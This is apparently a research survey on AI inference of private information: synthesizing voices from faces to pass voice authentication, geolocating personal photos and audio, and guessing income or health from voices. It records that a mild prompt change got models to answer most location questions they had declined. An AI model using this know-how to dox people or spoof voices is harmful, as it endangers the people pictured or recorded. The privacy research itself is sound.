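A test on people who have no videos online, with strangers of the same age and sex for comparison, could distinguish between these explanations. Nobody appears to have published such a test of Seedance 2.0 or any other general audio and video generator.

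ByteDance's evaluators rated sound quality, synchronization and how well the audio followed the prompt, none of which would show whether a voice belonged to the person in the picture. They also rated how well the output matched the references it was given. It scored 2.37 out of 5 when they supplied a picture of a subject with an audio reference, compared with 3.18 for a picture alone. The score combines appearance and sound, so the voice may not be what lowered it. But if Seedance 2.0 has trouble reproducing a voice from a recording, it probably can't reconstruct a stranger's voice almost perfectly from a photograph. It is therefore more likely that the model recognized Pan.

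### Splitting a voice in two

The best controlled evidence comes from Foice, a system that researchers built specifically to generate a synthetic voice from one photograph. In *Can I Hear Your Face?*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested whether such a voice could pass voice authentication. Authentication software compares a speaker with a stored recording and accepts the speaker if a similarity score exceeds a threshold.

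Foice represents a voice as a vector v that captures how a person sounds regardless of the words spoken. One network estimates v from a photograph, producing a vector f. People with similar faces can have different voices, so f can capture only the aspects of a voice that are related to the face.

The rest of the voice has to come from somewhere else. During training, a second network compresses the real v into a much shorter list of numbers, z, and a third network R tries to rebuild the voice from both parts:

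v ≈ R(f, z).

Because z is short, repeating information from f would waste space, so training pushes z to hold what the face doesn't show. Training also pushes the values of z to follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve, so that the system can later draw new values at random.

For a new person, the photograph determines f but not z. Foice draws many values of z and produces a different voice from each. The voices share the traits Foice predicted from the face and vary in everything else.

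Jiang and colleagues associate f with sex, age, bone structure and the lips, and z with parts of the body that a photograph doesn't show, such as the larynx and nasal cavity. This is their interpretation of a statistical split, and f may also reflect an accent common among people of the same apparent ethnicity.

The researchers trained Foice on one collection of celebrities and tested it on ten volunteers and a second collection that shares no people with the first, so it was not recognizing anyone.

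### What the volunteers' faces added

The volunteers ranged from their twenties to their fifties. Each stored a voice recording in a test account on the messaging app WeChat, and Foice then made 100 recordings from that person's photograph. WeChat accepted 29.7% of them on average, but the rate varied widely between volunteers: 65, 61, 60, 43, 23, 17, 11, 9, 6 and 2%.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether Foice used more than age and sex by cloning the voices of other speakers who were the same sex as each volunteer and within two years of the same age. They made the clones with SV2TTS, a program that imitates a voice from a recording, and tried them on WeChat. WeChat accepted 9.7% of the cloned voices on average, but none for three of the volunteers. For another volunteer, it accepted 21.6%, close to the 23% it accepted from Foice.

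The gap of 20 percentage points probably overstates what a face adds beyond age and sex. SV2TTS often produced noisy speech, some of it unintelligible, and even when it was given a volunteer's own voice, its output passed for only five of the ten. Some of the matched voices may therefore have failed because they sounded bad rather than because they belonged to the wrong person. The comparison also left ethnicity and accent unmatched. A stricter control would give Foice a photograph of a different person of the same age, sex and ethnicity, so that only the face differed.

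Still, some of the gap is probably real. In matching tests, Wen and colleagues' network and Kim and colleagues' human participants also stayed above chance when both faces had the same gender.

### The effect of many attempts

The most striking result in the paper is that Foice got into the WeChat accounts of all ten volunteers. This counts a volunteer as a success if at least one of the 100 recordings passed. If each recording passes with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of N recordings passes is

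1 − (1 − p)^N.

For the volunteer with a rate of 2%, the formula gives an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 recordings, even though 98 of them failed. Across all ten individual rates, the average chance is about 30% for one attempt and 64% for five. The headline figure would therefore have been much lower than 100% if the system locked the account after a few failures.

The researchers also tested Foice on 1,029 celebrities, using two commercial services and two academic models. Some recordings were too poor for the commercial services to enroll, so those tests covered fewer people. The table gives the percentage of people for whom at least one recording passed at the default or optimal threshold.

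| System | Foice, one recording | Foice, 100 recordings | Clone from a real recording, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | not tested | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| iFlytek | not tested | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| VGGVox | 10.9 | 67.6 | 39.6 |
| DeepSpeaker | 29.1 | 87.7 | 51.0 |

At Microsoft's default setting, Foice failed for 199 of 200 people, even with 100 recordings each. On the academic models, cloning from a real voice did far better than Foice when each had a single attempt. Foice scored higher only when it had 100 attempts and the clone had one. Likewise, on WeChat, Foice succeeded for all ten volunteers and the clone for five, but the clone had the higher success rate per recording.

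Extra attempts also help less than they would if everyone had the same p. With a 10.9% success rate for a single attempt on VGGVox, five independent attempts would succeed for 44% of people, but the measured figure was about 28%. Some people's voices are apparently close to what Foice predicts from their faces, so a few samples are enough to match them. For about a third of the people tested on VGGVox, the prediction was so far off that 100 samples were not enough.

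Passing authentication is also easier than sounding like a particular person. Jiang and colleagues explain that companies set low thresholds so that customers can log in from a noisy café. WeChat accepts nearly a tenth of voices cloned from strangers of the same age and sex as the speaker, so a pass shows only that a voice roughly resembles the speaker's, and people who know the speaker might not be fooled. A higher threshold would stop more synthetic voices but would also reject more genuine customers.

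### Detecting voices made from faces

Another defense is software that tries to tell synthetic speech from real speech. In *Can Current Detectors Catch Face-to-Voice Deepfake Attacks?*, Nguyen, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) tested four published detectors on 687 Foice recordings and almost 3,000 real ones. They then trained the detectors further on about 4,200 Foice recordings and tested them again. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

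| Detector | Foice recordings caught, before | Real recordings flagged, before | Foice recordings caught, after | Real recordings flagged, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST, which analyzes the raw waveform | 100 | 33 | 100 | 0.7 |
| Model designed to work across different generators | 46 | 0 | 100 | 0.3 |
| Model that looks for traces of a vocoder | 12 | 25 | 99.9 | 0.6 |
| TCM, which uses attention over time and channels | 100 | 87 | 75 | 5 |

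A vocoder, the component that turns a compact description of speech into a sound wave, can leave faint regularities in that wave.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the leading detectors consistently fail on Foice, but the detectors failed in different ways. One never flagged a real speaker as fake but missed over half the fakes. TCM caught every fake because it flagged nearly every recording as fake. AASIST did better than its false alarms suggest, since a different threshold would have given it an error rate of about 16% on both real and fake recordings, though that is still too high for a bank that handles thousands of calls a day.

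Further training nearly solved the problem for three of the four models, but it sometimes made detectors worse at recognizing other synthetic speech. On recordings from SpeechT5, a speech generator that none of the detectors had trained on, the further training lowered the vocoder detector's accuracy from 38.7% to 3.9% and TCM's by almost ten percentage points. AASIST's accuracy stayed about the same, and the model designed to work across generators improved.

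The researchers suspect that Foice is hard to detect because it starts from a face and so leaves few of the usual vocoder traces. This explanation is doubtful, because Foice uses the photograph only to choose the vector that describes the voice, then passes that vector to the same kind of synthesizer that SV2TTS uses. The sound wave should contain that synthesizer's traces wherever the vector came from. The detectors' near-perfect scores after further training suggest that it does contain consistent traces. Running the original detectors on voices that the same synthesizer had cloned from recordings would test the explanation directly. If the detectors also failed on those voices, starting from a face would not be the reason Foice is hard to detect.

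The results also provide little evidence about Seedance 2.0 and similar models, which generate the voice as part of a whole soundtrack with music and background noise. A detector can establish only that speech is synthetic, not whether the voice resembles a particular person or whether whoever made it started from a photograph.

### How much of a voice a face fixes

For a single measurable feature of the voice, such as its pitch Y, this question has an exact form. With F for the face,

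Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | F]) + E[Var(Y | F)].

The left side is the total variation in pitch across a group of people. The first term on the right is the variation in average pitch between faces, which is the part a perfect predictor could infer from photographs. The second is the variation that remains among people whose faces look the same to the predictor. The share of variation predictable from the face is the first term divided by the total.

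This share depends heavily on who is in the group. Suppose that half the people are men with an average pitch of 120 hertz and half are women with an average of 210, and that the standard deviation within each sex is 20. The variance between the sexes is 45² = 2,025 and the variance within them is 20² = 400. A system that only classifies faces as male or female would account for 2,025 / 2,425, or 84%, of the variation in pitch in this group, but none of it in a group of men.

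A voice has many features besides pitch, so researchers usually compare voice vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. Shi and colleagues used this method to test Vclip, the 2026 system that matches faces with voices. They generated 5,000 artificial voices, had Vclip choose the ten that best suited a photograph, and compared those ten with the voice of the person pictured. They repeated this for 500 pairs of faces and voices.

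| Voice | Similarity to the real voice | Fit with the face |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial voice chosen without regard to the face | 0.131 | 0.021 |
| Artificial voice chosen by Vclip's best method | 0.254 | 0.313 |
| Reference value | 0.588 (clone from a recording) | 0.307 (the person's real voice) |

Choosing a voice from the photograph closed about 27% of the gap between an arbitrary voice and a clone, measured by cosine similarity to the real voice. This figure is rough, since cosine similarity doesn't measure the percentage of a voice that was matched, and part of the improvement must come from choosing a voice of the right sex. Shi and colleagues conclude that the chosen voices are far from a prediction of the person's real voice, and that a face does not contain enough information to reconstruct it.

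The last column shows that the artificial voices fit the faces as well as the real voices did, at least as measured by a second copy of Vclip. Many different voices suit the same face, so people who have never heard someone speak may find a generated voice believable even if it differs from the real one. Pan's followers could judge the likeness only because they already knew how he sounded.

Research on face-based speech has often measured how well a voice suits a face instead of how closely it resembles the speaker's real voice, and Jiang and colleagues criticize several earlier systems for this. *Progressive Facial Granularity Aggregation with Bilateral Attribute-based Enhancement for Face-to-Speech Synthesis* (2025) measures the two separately. Listeners rated how similar each synthetic voice was to the real speaker's and, in another task, chose which of four voices best suited a photograph.

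Other results from Foice suggest that the information in a face is mostly coarse. Foice worked almost as well with extremely blurry photographs, which still show a person's sex and rough age but not the shape of the lips. Jiang and colleagues also edited pictures of 50 people to enlarge or shrink one feature at a time. The pitch of the synthetic voice differed from the person's real pitch by 15.8% when they enlarged the nose and by 18.4% when they shrank it. They take this change of 2.6 percentage points, the largest for any feature, as evidence that Foice links noses with pitch. But it is small compared with the error in both cases, which was at least two and a half semitones, an obvious difference to most listeners.

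Developers who need a particular person's voice in a video generally supply it. *Identity as Presence* (2026), from Tencent and Peking University, describes a model that generates audio and video together, using each character's appearance and voice as references. The paper focuses on matching each voice to the correct face when several people appear.

A large general model may still infer more about a voice from a photograph than Foice or Vclip, because Foice is a proof of concept with a simple design and both were trained on far less material than a commercial video generator probably uses. More data and a larger network can bring a model closer to the best possible prediction, but they can't reduce the variation in voice among people who look the same. Identical twins who grew up in different cities may have different accents, and a portrait of one gives a model almost no way to tell which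 accent to use.

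## Inferring a location from a photograph or recording

A photograph usually contains evidence of where it was taken, because the background shows the place. General-purpose models can often name the right city from an ordinary snapshot, and sometimes the right street, even after the user has removed the coordinates from the file.

### From clues to coordinates

*Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows the process using GeoTrace, a set of prompts that takes a commercial model through a photo in a fixed order. The model first lists the visible evidence under 20 headings, such as language, road infrastructure, building materials, plants and climate, with a confidence for each item. It may not name a location at this stage, so that an early guess doesn't affect which evidence it lists. It then chooses a country, a state or province, a city, a neighborhood and finally a street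 or named place, searching the web to check each candidate against the clues. Before giving coordinates, it checks that all the levels agree. If the evidence is too weak for a precise location, it is supposed to give a coarser answer.

In one example, a photo taken from above shows a shopping street with Sephora and Blue Nile storefronts and, faintly in the distance, a sign for Pinstripes. All three are chains, and none of the signs names a city. The model found that all three had branches in Domain Northside, a development in Austin, Texas, and gave that as the location. It also inferred that the photo was taken from an upper floor of a particular apartment building, facing south. If that is right, the photo may have revealed where the photographer lives, even though it shows no people.

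Several weak clues can together narrow down a location far more than any one of them alone. If three chains each have a branch in one out of ten large shopping districts, independently of one another, all three will appear together in only about one district in a thousand. Real clues narrow the search less than this because chains with similar customers tend to open near each other, but three ordinary shop signs can still leave very few candidates.

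Different clues matter at different scales. When Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, placed a photo within a kilometer of the right spot, its written reasoning cited signs in 69% of cases and small pieces of infrastructure in 66%. When it got only the general region right, it cited plants and climate in 75% of cases each. The reasoning may differ from what determined the answer. The counts also leave out failures, so they don't show how often the model misplaces photos with legible signs. But the pattern is plausible, and it explains why editing a few small details before posting a photo can mislead a model.

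Expert humans work in a similar order. Radu Casapu is the reigning world champion of GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess the location of a Google Street View scene. In Georgia Tech's *Researchers Use GeoGuessr Champion to Test Geolocation Accuracy in VLMs*, he explains that he starts with roads and electricity poles, which are often consistent throughout a country, and then uses vegetation, landscape and architecture to narrow the location down. In *GeoRC*, Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) suspect that models still trail such experts because they miss fine detail in high-resolution images.

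Tools can make up for some of that. The agent in *REVERSE* (2026), a model that chooses and runs tools over several steps, can zoom in to read small text, run a reverse image search on a cropped part of the picture, and search the web for words. These tools make it harder to distinguish inference from disclosure. If the reverse search finds the same picture on a page that names the town, the model is reading a location that someone else has already published.

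### DoxBench and the 1,850-foot standard

Many tests use landmarks or street scenes, which are unlike the pictures people post of themselves and their homes. For *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) therefore took 500 photos with iPhones in six parts of California, including San Francisco, Los Angeles and San Diego. ("Doxing" means publishing someone's private details, such as a home address.) They staged selfies and pictures of homes. They also photographed reflections in glass and car bodies, after a stalker located the Japanese singer Ena Matsuoka from a reflection in her eyes. Their test, DoxBench, has three risk levels. Level 1 photos show an identifiable person away from home, level 2 photos show a home or its immediate surroundings without an identifiable person, and level 3 photos show both.

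The researchers asked 13 models "Where is it?", had them answer with an address, and measured how far that address was from the true location. They also recruited 268 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk who could search the internet but had less than six months' experience working out locations.

Luo and colleagues counted an answer as precise if it fell within 1,850 feet (564 meters) of the correct location. They took this distance from the California Consumer Privacy Act, which treats "precise geolocation" within that radius as sensitive personal information. Because the law's definition concerns data derived from a device, such as a phone's coordinates, a precise inference from a picture does not by itself mean that anyone broke the law. A circle of that radius covers about one square kilometer, which in a suburb could include a thousand homes. A precise answer therefore identifies a neighborhood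 but not necessarily a specific house, although someone who also has a picture of the house could find it by driving around.

The table gives percentages of all questions, and a missing answer counts as a miss.

| Participant | Answered, one guess | Within 1,850 feet, one guess | Within 1,850 feet, three guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5 | 19.7 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5 | 78.4 | 17.4 | 22.0 |
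| OpenAI o3 | 80.8 | 14.7 | 20.1 |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 15.6 | 4.9 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.0 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Non-expert people | 99.1 | 6.0 | not reported |

Seven of the 13 were reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. They averaged 11.6% with one guess and 15.0% with three. Their scores varied widely, mostly because the Claude models rarely gave an address.

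GPT-4o scored low partly because it left most questions unanswered. It answered only 13% of them, but nearly half of those answers were within 1,850 feet of the true location. The missing answers may have reflected a privacy safeguard, or the model may have answered only when its confidence was high. To test this, the researchers told it to analyze the visual clues before answering. GPT-4o then answered 74% of the questions it had previously left unanswered, but it placed only 12% of those photos within 1,850 feet. After the same change, Claude Opus 4 answered 94% of its unanswered questions and placed 4% within that distance. So the photos the models had declined to locate were mostly hard ones, and a mild change of prompt produced answers for most of them. A low score when a model is simply asked for a location is therefore weak evidence that it will not reveal one.

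Accuracy was lower for private spaces. With one guess, accuracy fell by 11.1 percentage points from level 1 to level 2 and by another 2.8 points at level 3. For reflections, accuracy was only 3.5%. Pictures of homes probably show fewer shop signs and distinctive buildings than pictures of public places do. The lower accuracy is somewhat reassuring, since a stalker most wants to find the victim's home, but it does not mean that pictures of homes are safe.

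DoxBench also mixes inference with disclosure. The researchers deliberately included house numbers and license plates in some scenes, and text on street signs was among the clues that models used most. Other frequent clues, such as the style of garbage bins, require inference. The scores do not separate the two, so they measure the practical risk of posting such photos better than they measure inference. The models did not tend to avoid sensitive clues, though whether they should depends on who is asking and why.

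### Counting location in bits

Luo and colleagues also wanted one number that combines how often a model answers with how close it gets. Their measure, GLARE, is

100 × [H(v) + v log₂(A₀ / (π d₅₀ d̄))],

where v is the share of questions the model answers, d₅₀ the median error, d̄ the mean error and A₀ the land area of the Earth, about 149 million square kilometers. The fraction compares all the land on Earth with the area around a typical answer, and the logarithm counts how many times one would have to halve the Earth's land to get down to that area. Each halving is one bit. The term H(v) = −v log₂ v − (1 − v) log₂(1 − v) is the uncertainty about whether the model will answer at all.

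With one guess, GPT-5 had a median error of 4.35 km and a mean error of 11.26 km. The area is π × 4.35 × 11.26, or about 154 square kilometers. This is 1/968,000 of the Earth's land area, which corresponds to 19.9 halvings. GPT-5 answered 78.4% of the time, so the second term is 0.784 × 19.9 = 15.6 bits. Adding 0.75 bits for H(v) gives 16.3 bits. The published score is 1,634 "bits" because the formula multiplies the total by 100 to make scores easier to compare.

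The non-experts scored 13.1 true bits. The gap is larger than it looks because each bit is a factor of two and GPT-5's unanswered questions lowered its score. When it did answer, the area was about a hundred times smaller than for the human answers.

However, much of the score comes from the easy part of the task. California makes up roughly one part in 370 of the Earth's land, so naming the state is worth about 8.5 bits. Narrowing the location from 154 square kilometers to the one square kilometer of the legal standard takes another 7.3 bits. A model can therefore score highly without coming close to identifying a house. The term H(v) is also odd, because whether a model tends to answer doesn't reveal where a photo was taken, but the term never exceeds one bit and so hardly changes the ranking.

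### Recognizing the photographer instead of the place

For years, specialized systems got the best scores on standard location tests. These systems train on large collections of pictures with known coordinates, or search such collections for similar pictures. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reports where the pictures in five standard tests came from. In four of the five, between 56% and 98% of the test images belonged to people who had also contributed to those collections. The fifth had no such overlap, but its images came from only 198 photographers.

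One person's pictures tend to share a camera and framing habits and to come from a few regions. A system can therefore match a test image to other pictures by the same person and copy their location without having learned anything about the place. Jiang and colleagues call this photographer leakage and demonstrated it with a simple method that finds the most similar reference image and returns its coordinates. On OpenStreetView-5M, a large collection of street-level images, the best match came from the same photographer 58% of the time, compared with the 32% they would expect if authorship made no difference. Among matches 200 to 1,000 km from the true location, where the method can't have been recognizing the place, the figures were 45% and 10%.

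To measure the effect on accuracy, the researchers divided OpenStreetView-5M again so that no photographer appeared in both the training and the test images. This made the training set smaller, so for comparison they made another version by removing the same number of images at random. PLONK, the leading specialized system, named the right country for 73.2% of test images after the random removal and for 46.6% after the separation by photographer. The separation also left some areas with no training images, but PLONK's accuracy fell by almost 25 percentage points even in areas that still had some.

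The next table compares specialized systems with two general models, Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol. The country scores are for a sample of 5,000 street-level images, so PLONK's differ slightly from those above. The last two columns are for YFCC4k, which contains 4,536 photos from Flickr. All figures are percentages.

| System | Right country, usual data | Right country, photographers separated | Within 1 km, usual data | Within 1 km, photographers separated |
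|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLONK | 73.6 | 46.9 | not tested | not tested |
| GeoRanker | 70.8 | 47.8 | 32.7 | 12.1 |
| Most similar image | 70.7 | 42.4 | 27.3 | 8.3 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 66.4 | 66.4 | 24.3 | 24.3 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 57.9 | 57.9 | 17.2 | 17.2 |

The general models do not use the reference data, so their scores stay the same and they move to first and second place as the others fall. Someone who wants to find a stranger usually has a photo taken by a person whose pictures are in no reference collection, and the general models are clearly better on such photos. They are also much easier to obtain than a research system that needs its own database. The old rankings were therefore misleading in making specialized systems look like the main danger to privacy.

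The specialized systems remain a threat to people who have posted many pictures with coordinates. GeoRanker, which searches a database and then ranks the candidate locations, beat Gemini-3.8-Flash by 6.4 points on Flickr photos whose photographers were in its database, but trailed it by 9.5 points on photos by other photographers.

The general models may have benefited from a similar overlap, because Flickr photos may be in their undisclosed training data. Jiang and colleagues looked for signs of memorized coordinates and found few. Each of the two models placed only about 0.5% of the Flickr photos within ten meters of their true locations, while G3, a retrieval system whose database contained 467 of the test photos, placed 14.4% that close. This makes large-scale memorization of coordinates unlikely, but the test would not detect a model that had learned which town a photographer usually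 works in.

The researchers found GPS coordinates printed on 274 of the 5,000 street-level images, so a model could read those locations instead of inferring them. Even if Gemini-3.8-Flash got all 274 right, its country accuracy on the rest would still be 64.5%, so the ranking holds. The printed coordinates are a more serious problem for the short-range results, because they could explain most of the 7% of street-level images (about 350) that the model placed within a kilometer. Its 24.3% on Flickr photos is better evidence that it can locate images precisely, although tourist landmarks probably make some of those photos easy.

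### Accuracy in 2026, with and without web search

Shi and colleagues collected 525 outdoor photos from around the world, excluding any with famous landmarks, visible metadata or anything else that directly revealed the location. They then tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on these photos in several ways. The table shows the percentage of photos the model placed within each distance of the true location.

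| Method | Within 1 km | Within 25 km |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 7.6 | 39.2 |
| Plain question with web search | 11.1 | 37.5 |
| GeoTrace, which includes web search | 17.0 | 48.4 |

Web search helped the model find the exact spot but not the right city. The larger gain came from making it list the clues and then narrow down the location, starting with the country. One model's score thus more than doubled without any change to the model, which shows how much a test result depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to get the best performance they can from a model.

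With the same prompts, Gemini-3-Flash placed 25.7% of the photos within a kilometer. Its median error was 9 km, but a few answers on the wrong continent raised the mean to 521 km. An attacker can't tell from the average error whether a particular answer is close or far off. But at 12 to 17 cents per photo, they can afford to try many pictures of the same person and see where the answers cluster.

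A test close to California's standard gives somewhat lower figures. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground*, used 2,524 street photos posted with check-ins on the app Foursquare, and counted answers within 500 meters as correct. Without tools, GPT-5.5 located 5.3% of the photos within that distance, Gemini-3.1-Pro 11.1% and Gemini-3.0-Flash 14.9%. The researchers then built a system around Gemini-3.0-Flash that proposes up to three locations, notes what is doubtful about each, and uses web searches and map data, such as elevation and nearby businesses, to support, adjust or reject them. This raised the score by only two points, to 16.9%, perhaps because a search can only confirm a place that the model has already thought of or can describe in words.

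*GeoGuesser Bench* compares more models and shows why search sometimes backfires. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models in an offline copy of Street View, where the models could turn, zoom and walk for up to 40 steps. Part of the test came from 42 rounds of the GeoGuessr world finals. An answer d kilometers from the true location earns 5,000 × exp(−10d / 14,917) points. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest average of the models, 4,352 out of 5,000 points, which corresponds to an error of 207 km. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770 points, or 70 km. The finalists had only a minute per round, but they could mark their guess on a map, and counting only the better of two guesses raised their average.

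Mao and colleagues gave 13 of the models web search. It improved seven of them on the championship rounds, but only four on a separate set of 80 locations. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, nearly doubled its championship score from 2,016 to 3,999 points, mainly because it stopped answering "I do not know". Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 1,698 points to zero because it used up its steps on searches. It was able to read the scene, since it scored 3,939 points when it could only look around and not move.

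When Mao and colleagues asked for place names instead of coordinates, the five best models named the country correctly 82% to 89% of the time, but the street only 27% to 46% of the time. The street percentages represent only three to five correct answers out of 11 questions. A Street View panorama also shows much more than a snapshot, so these results are hard to apply to personal photos.

Together, the tests suggest that a good general model can locate about 5% to 25% of ordinary outdoor photos to within about a kilometer, depending on the photos, the model and the prompt. Most of the tested models already have successors, so the range is probably higher today.

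### Location from sound

A recording can also contain clues to where it was made, such as a language, an announcement or birdsong. The main test of how well general models infer location from audio is AGL1K, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *The Sonar Moment*. It has 1,444 clips from 72 countries and territories, all from Aporee, a website where volunteers put recordings on a world map.

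Gemini 3 Pro did best of the 16 models tested. It named the right country for 51% of the clips, compared with 1% for random answers, and placed 19% within 10 km of the true location and 7% within 1 km. Half of its answers were within 480 km. The best open-weight model by average distance, Xiaomi's Mimo-Audio, named the right country for 20%.

Gemini 3 Pro was much more accurate on clips with speech, with a mean error of 1,548 km, compared with 3,727 km for clips without. In one clip, someone mentions traveling toward Uppsala via Arlanda and Knivsta, and three of the four models tested worked out that the recording came from Stockholm. A transcript would have been enough for that inference. In another clip, Gemini 3 Pro combined a call to prayer with French speech, gulls, sea wind and motorcycles in narrow streets to infer that the location was Essaouira in Morocco. Most of the other models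 guessed Istanbul or Mumbai based on the call to prayer. Testing the models on transcripts alone would show how often the words are enough.

Gemini 3 Pro also gave Berlin as the location of an audio clip with no speech, citing a blackbird, the traffic and the "architectural style". Audio can't show what a building looks like, though it may carry an echo. The model may have reached a correct answer and then given reasons that had little to do with it, so all clue counts based on a model's own explanations call for caution.

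The headline scores are also higher than they would be for an arbitrary recording, because Zhang and colleagues selected clips that seemed possible to locate. They gave each clip a score

l = Σ aᵢtᵢ − Σ bⱼtⱼ,

where tᵢ is the share of the clip taken up by a helpful kind of sound, such as speech, and tⱼ the share taken up by an unhelpful kind, such as rain. The weights aᵢ and bⱼ came from an earlier Gemini model. Other language models judged how much each sound had contributed to its reasoning, and the researchers compared cases in which it came within 1,000 km with cases in which it did not. They kept clips with a score above 1 and then chose the final set by hand. The procedure is sensible for building a test, but it favors recordings that suit Gemini's way of reasoning, and Gemini models then took the top places. The average errors also imply that about 71% of the chosen clips contain speech,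 which is the easier kind.

Gemini 3 Pro's most common mistake was to identify a language correctly but choose the wrong country among those where people speak it. Private recordings probably contain even fewer clues to their location. Contributors to Aporee set out to capture what a place sounds like, whereas a voice message from a kitchen may contain only one speaker and the noise of dishes. Clips in which such noise covered the speech scored low on how easy they were to locate.

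## Inferring health and social position from voices, images and scans

A voice message may hold few clues to where it was recorded, but it always contains the speaker's voice. Wang and colleagues tested 13 general audio models on HearSay, a January 2026 benchmark of 22,064 clips that covers eight attributes: age, gender, education, income, social stratum, accent, weight and health.

Most of the clips come from public lectures. The researchers took labels from the speakers' official biographies, discarded anything a biography only implied, and had people check the rest. The data on weight, health and some of the ages came from existing research collections. The prompt told each model to act as a "forensic vocal profiler", ignore the words and judge only the sound. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the answers.

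The table gives the percentage of correct answers, counting refusals as wrong. The chance column assumes that the categories in the paper's examples are equally common.

| Attribute | Categories | Chance | Average of nine open models | Best of all 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 50 | 92.9 | 96.4 |
| Accent | 7 | 14 | 25.9 | 54.1 |
| Age | 4 | 25 | 30.5 | 50.3 |
| Weight | 4 | 25 | 25.0 | 43.8 |
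| Social stratum | 3 | 33 | 26.6 | 47.2 |
| Income | 3 | 33 | 25.9 | 61.2 |
| Education | 4 | 25 | 14.5 | 58.3 |
| Health | 2 | 50 | 42.9 | 49.6 |

On average, the open models clearly beat chance only for gender and accent. They did slightly better than chance for age, and worse than chance for education, income and social stratum. Refusals partly explain the below-chance results. The models also answered in their own words, so an answer could fail to match any category.

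The last column shows the best model's score for each attribute separately, so it looks more alarming. Qwen3-Omni-Flash, from the Chinese company Alibaba, led on income with 61.2% but scored 8.0% on social stratum. This gap is odd for two such closely related traits and suggests that some of these scores depend on which answer a model gives by default.

The models did no better than chance at labelling audio clips as healthy or ill. Many scored around 47%, and none reached 50%, even on the questions it answered. Always giving the more common of the two labels would be right at least half the time. The 1,452 clips contained coughs, laughs, sighs and throat clearing rather than speech, so the test provides little evidence about whether a model can detect illness in someone's speech.

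### Transcripts and blank recordings

Wang and colleagues also gave models transcripts of the clips without the sound. Accuracy fell below the random baseline, and they conclude that the inferences come from the voice and not the words. The size of the drop casts some doubt on this conclusion, because accuracy should stay near the baseline if the words are merely uninformative. A score well below it suggests that many replies gave no usable answer. The comparison would be cleaner if the models were forced to choose a category.

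In one of the paper's examples, a model concluded that a speaker had a doctorate partly because the speech took place in a "formal, academic setting". A lecture recording also carries traces of the room and the microphone, which may have contributed to that conclusion.

For the blank-input control, the researchers played the models empty audio, recorded each one's most common answer as its default, and checked how often it gave the same answer to real clips. Qwen3-Omni-Flash's answers to real clips differed greatly from its defaults. MERaLION, a model from Singapore, rarely departed from its defaults, yet it had the second-highest score for income, 51.7%. Its default answer probably matched the most common label, which would mean the income labels are less evenly spread than the paper describes. If so, the voice may have added only about ten percentage points to the best income score, rather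 than the 28 points by which that score exceeds chance.

HearSay did not match its speakers on age and sex. Older lecturers are more likely to have a doctorate and a high income, so a model could infer both from signs of age in the voice. Qwen3-Omni-Flash got the speaker's age right only 21% of the time, which makes this a less likely explanation for its results but doesn't rule it out, because a model can respond to a cue that it can't name correctly.

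### Reasoning and protective prompts

Asking models to reason step by step raised accuracy for some and lowered it for others. Qwen3-Omni-Flash's accuracy rose by 22.1 points for accent, 10.8 for income and 7.0 for education, while Kimi-Audio's fell by 13.7 points for income and Qwen2.5-Omni's fell by 23.5 points for weight.

Kimi-Audio scored only 2% on income in the main results, so its accuracy could not have fallen 13.7 points from there. The numbers are consistent if the main results already include step-by-step reasoning. In that case, Qwen3-Omni-Flash's accuracy on accents would be about 6% without reasoning and 28% with it. A tester who tried the question only without reasoning would have concluded that the model couldn't recognize accents.

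The researchers then tried a protective prompt on six models, instructing them to be mindful of privacy and to avoid speculative inferences about sensitive attributes unless the task required them. The table shows the average refusal rate in percent.

| Attribute | Without the protective prompt | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 27.8 | 99.9 |
| Education | 5.2 | 58.0 |
| Social stratum | 7.2 | 55.2 |
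| Health | 15.0 | 43.7 |
| Weight | 17.1 | 37.7 |
| Age | 1.2 | 31.6 |
| Accent | 0.1 | 14.5 |
| Gender | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Individual models differed widely from the averages. With the protective prompt, Kimi-Audio refused 98% of questions about age, while Qwen3-Omni-Flash refused fewer than 1%. Refusals seem to depend on how sensitive a topic sounds rather than on how well a model can infer the answer. The models almost always refused to guess income, which most infer badly, and almost never refused to state gender, which they infer very well.

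Part of the improvement may also have occurred simply because the protective prompt dropped the "forensic vocal profiler" role, so the models were no longer instructed to profile anyone. Such a prompt helps only when the company running an app writes the instructions.

GPT-4o-Audio scored low partly because it often refused to answer. Even without the protective prompt, it declined 100% of questions about weight, 94% about income and 63% about gender.

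### Why most positive results for a rare condition are wrong

A model could perform much better than those in HearSay and still be wrong about most of the people it flags as ill. Suppose a condition affects 1% of people, and a voice test flags 90% of those who have it (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity).

Among 10,000 people, 100 have the condition and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 who are well. The probability that a flagged person is ill is therefore

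90 / (90 + 990) ≈ 8.3%.

Eleven out of twelve positive results are false. The test is right 90% of the time, while calling everyone healthy would be right 99% of the time but would never find anyone who was ill. For half of the positive results to be correct, the specificity would have to rise to about 99.1%.

Researchers often test models on sets with roughly equal numbers of each label. On such a set, about nine in ten positive results from the same test would be correct, but this figure does not apply to a population in which the condition is rare.

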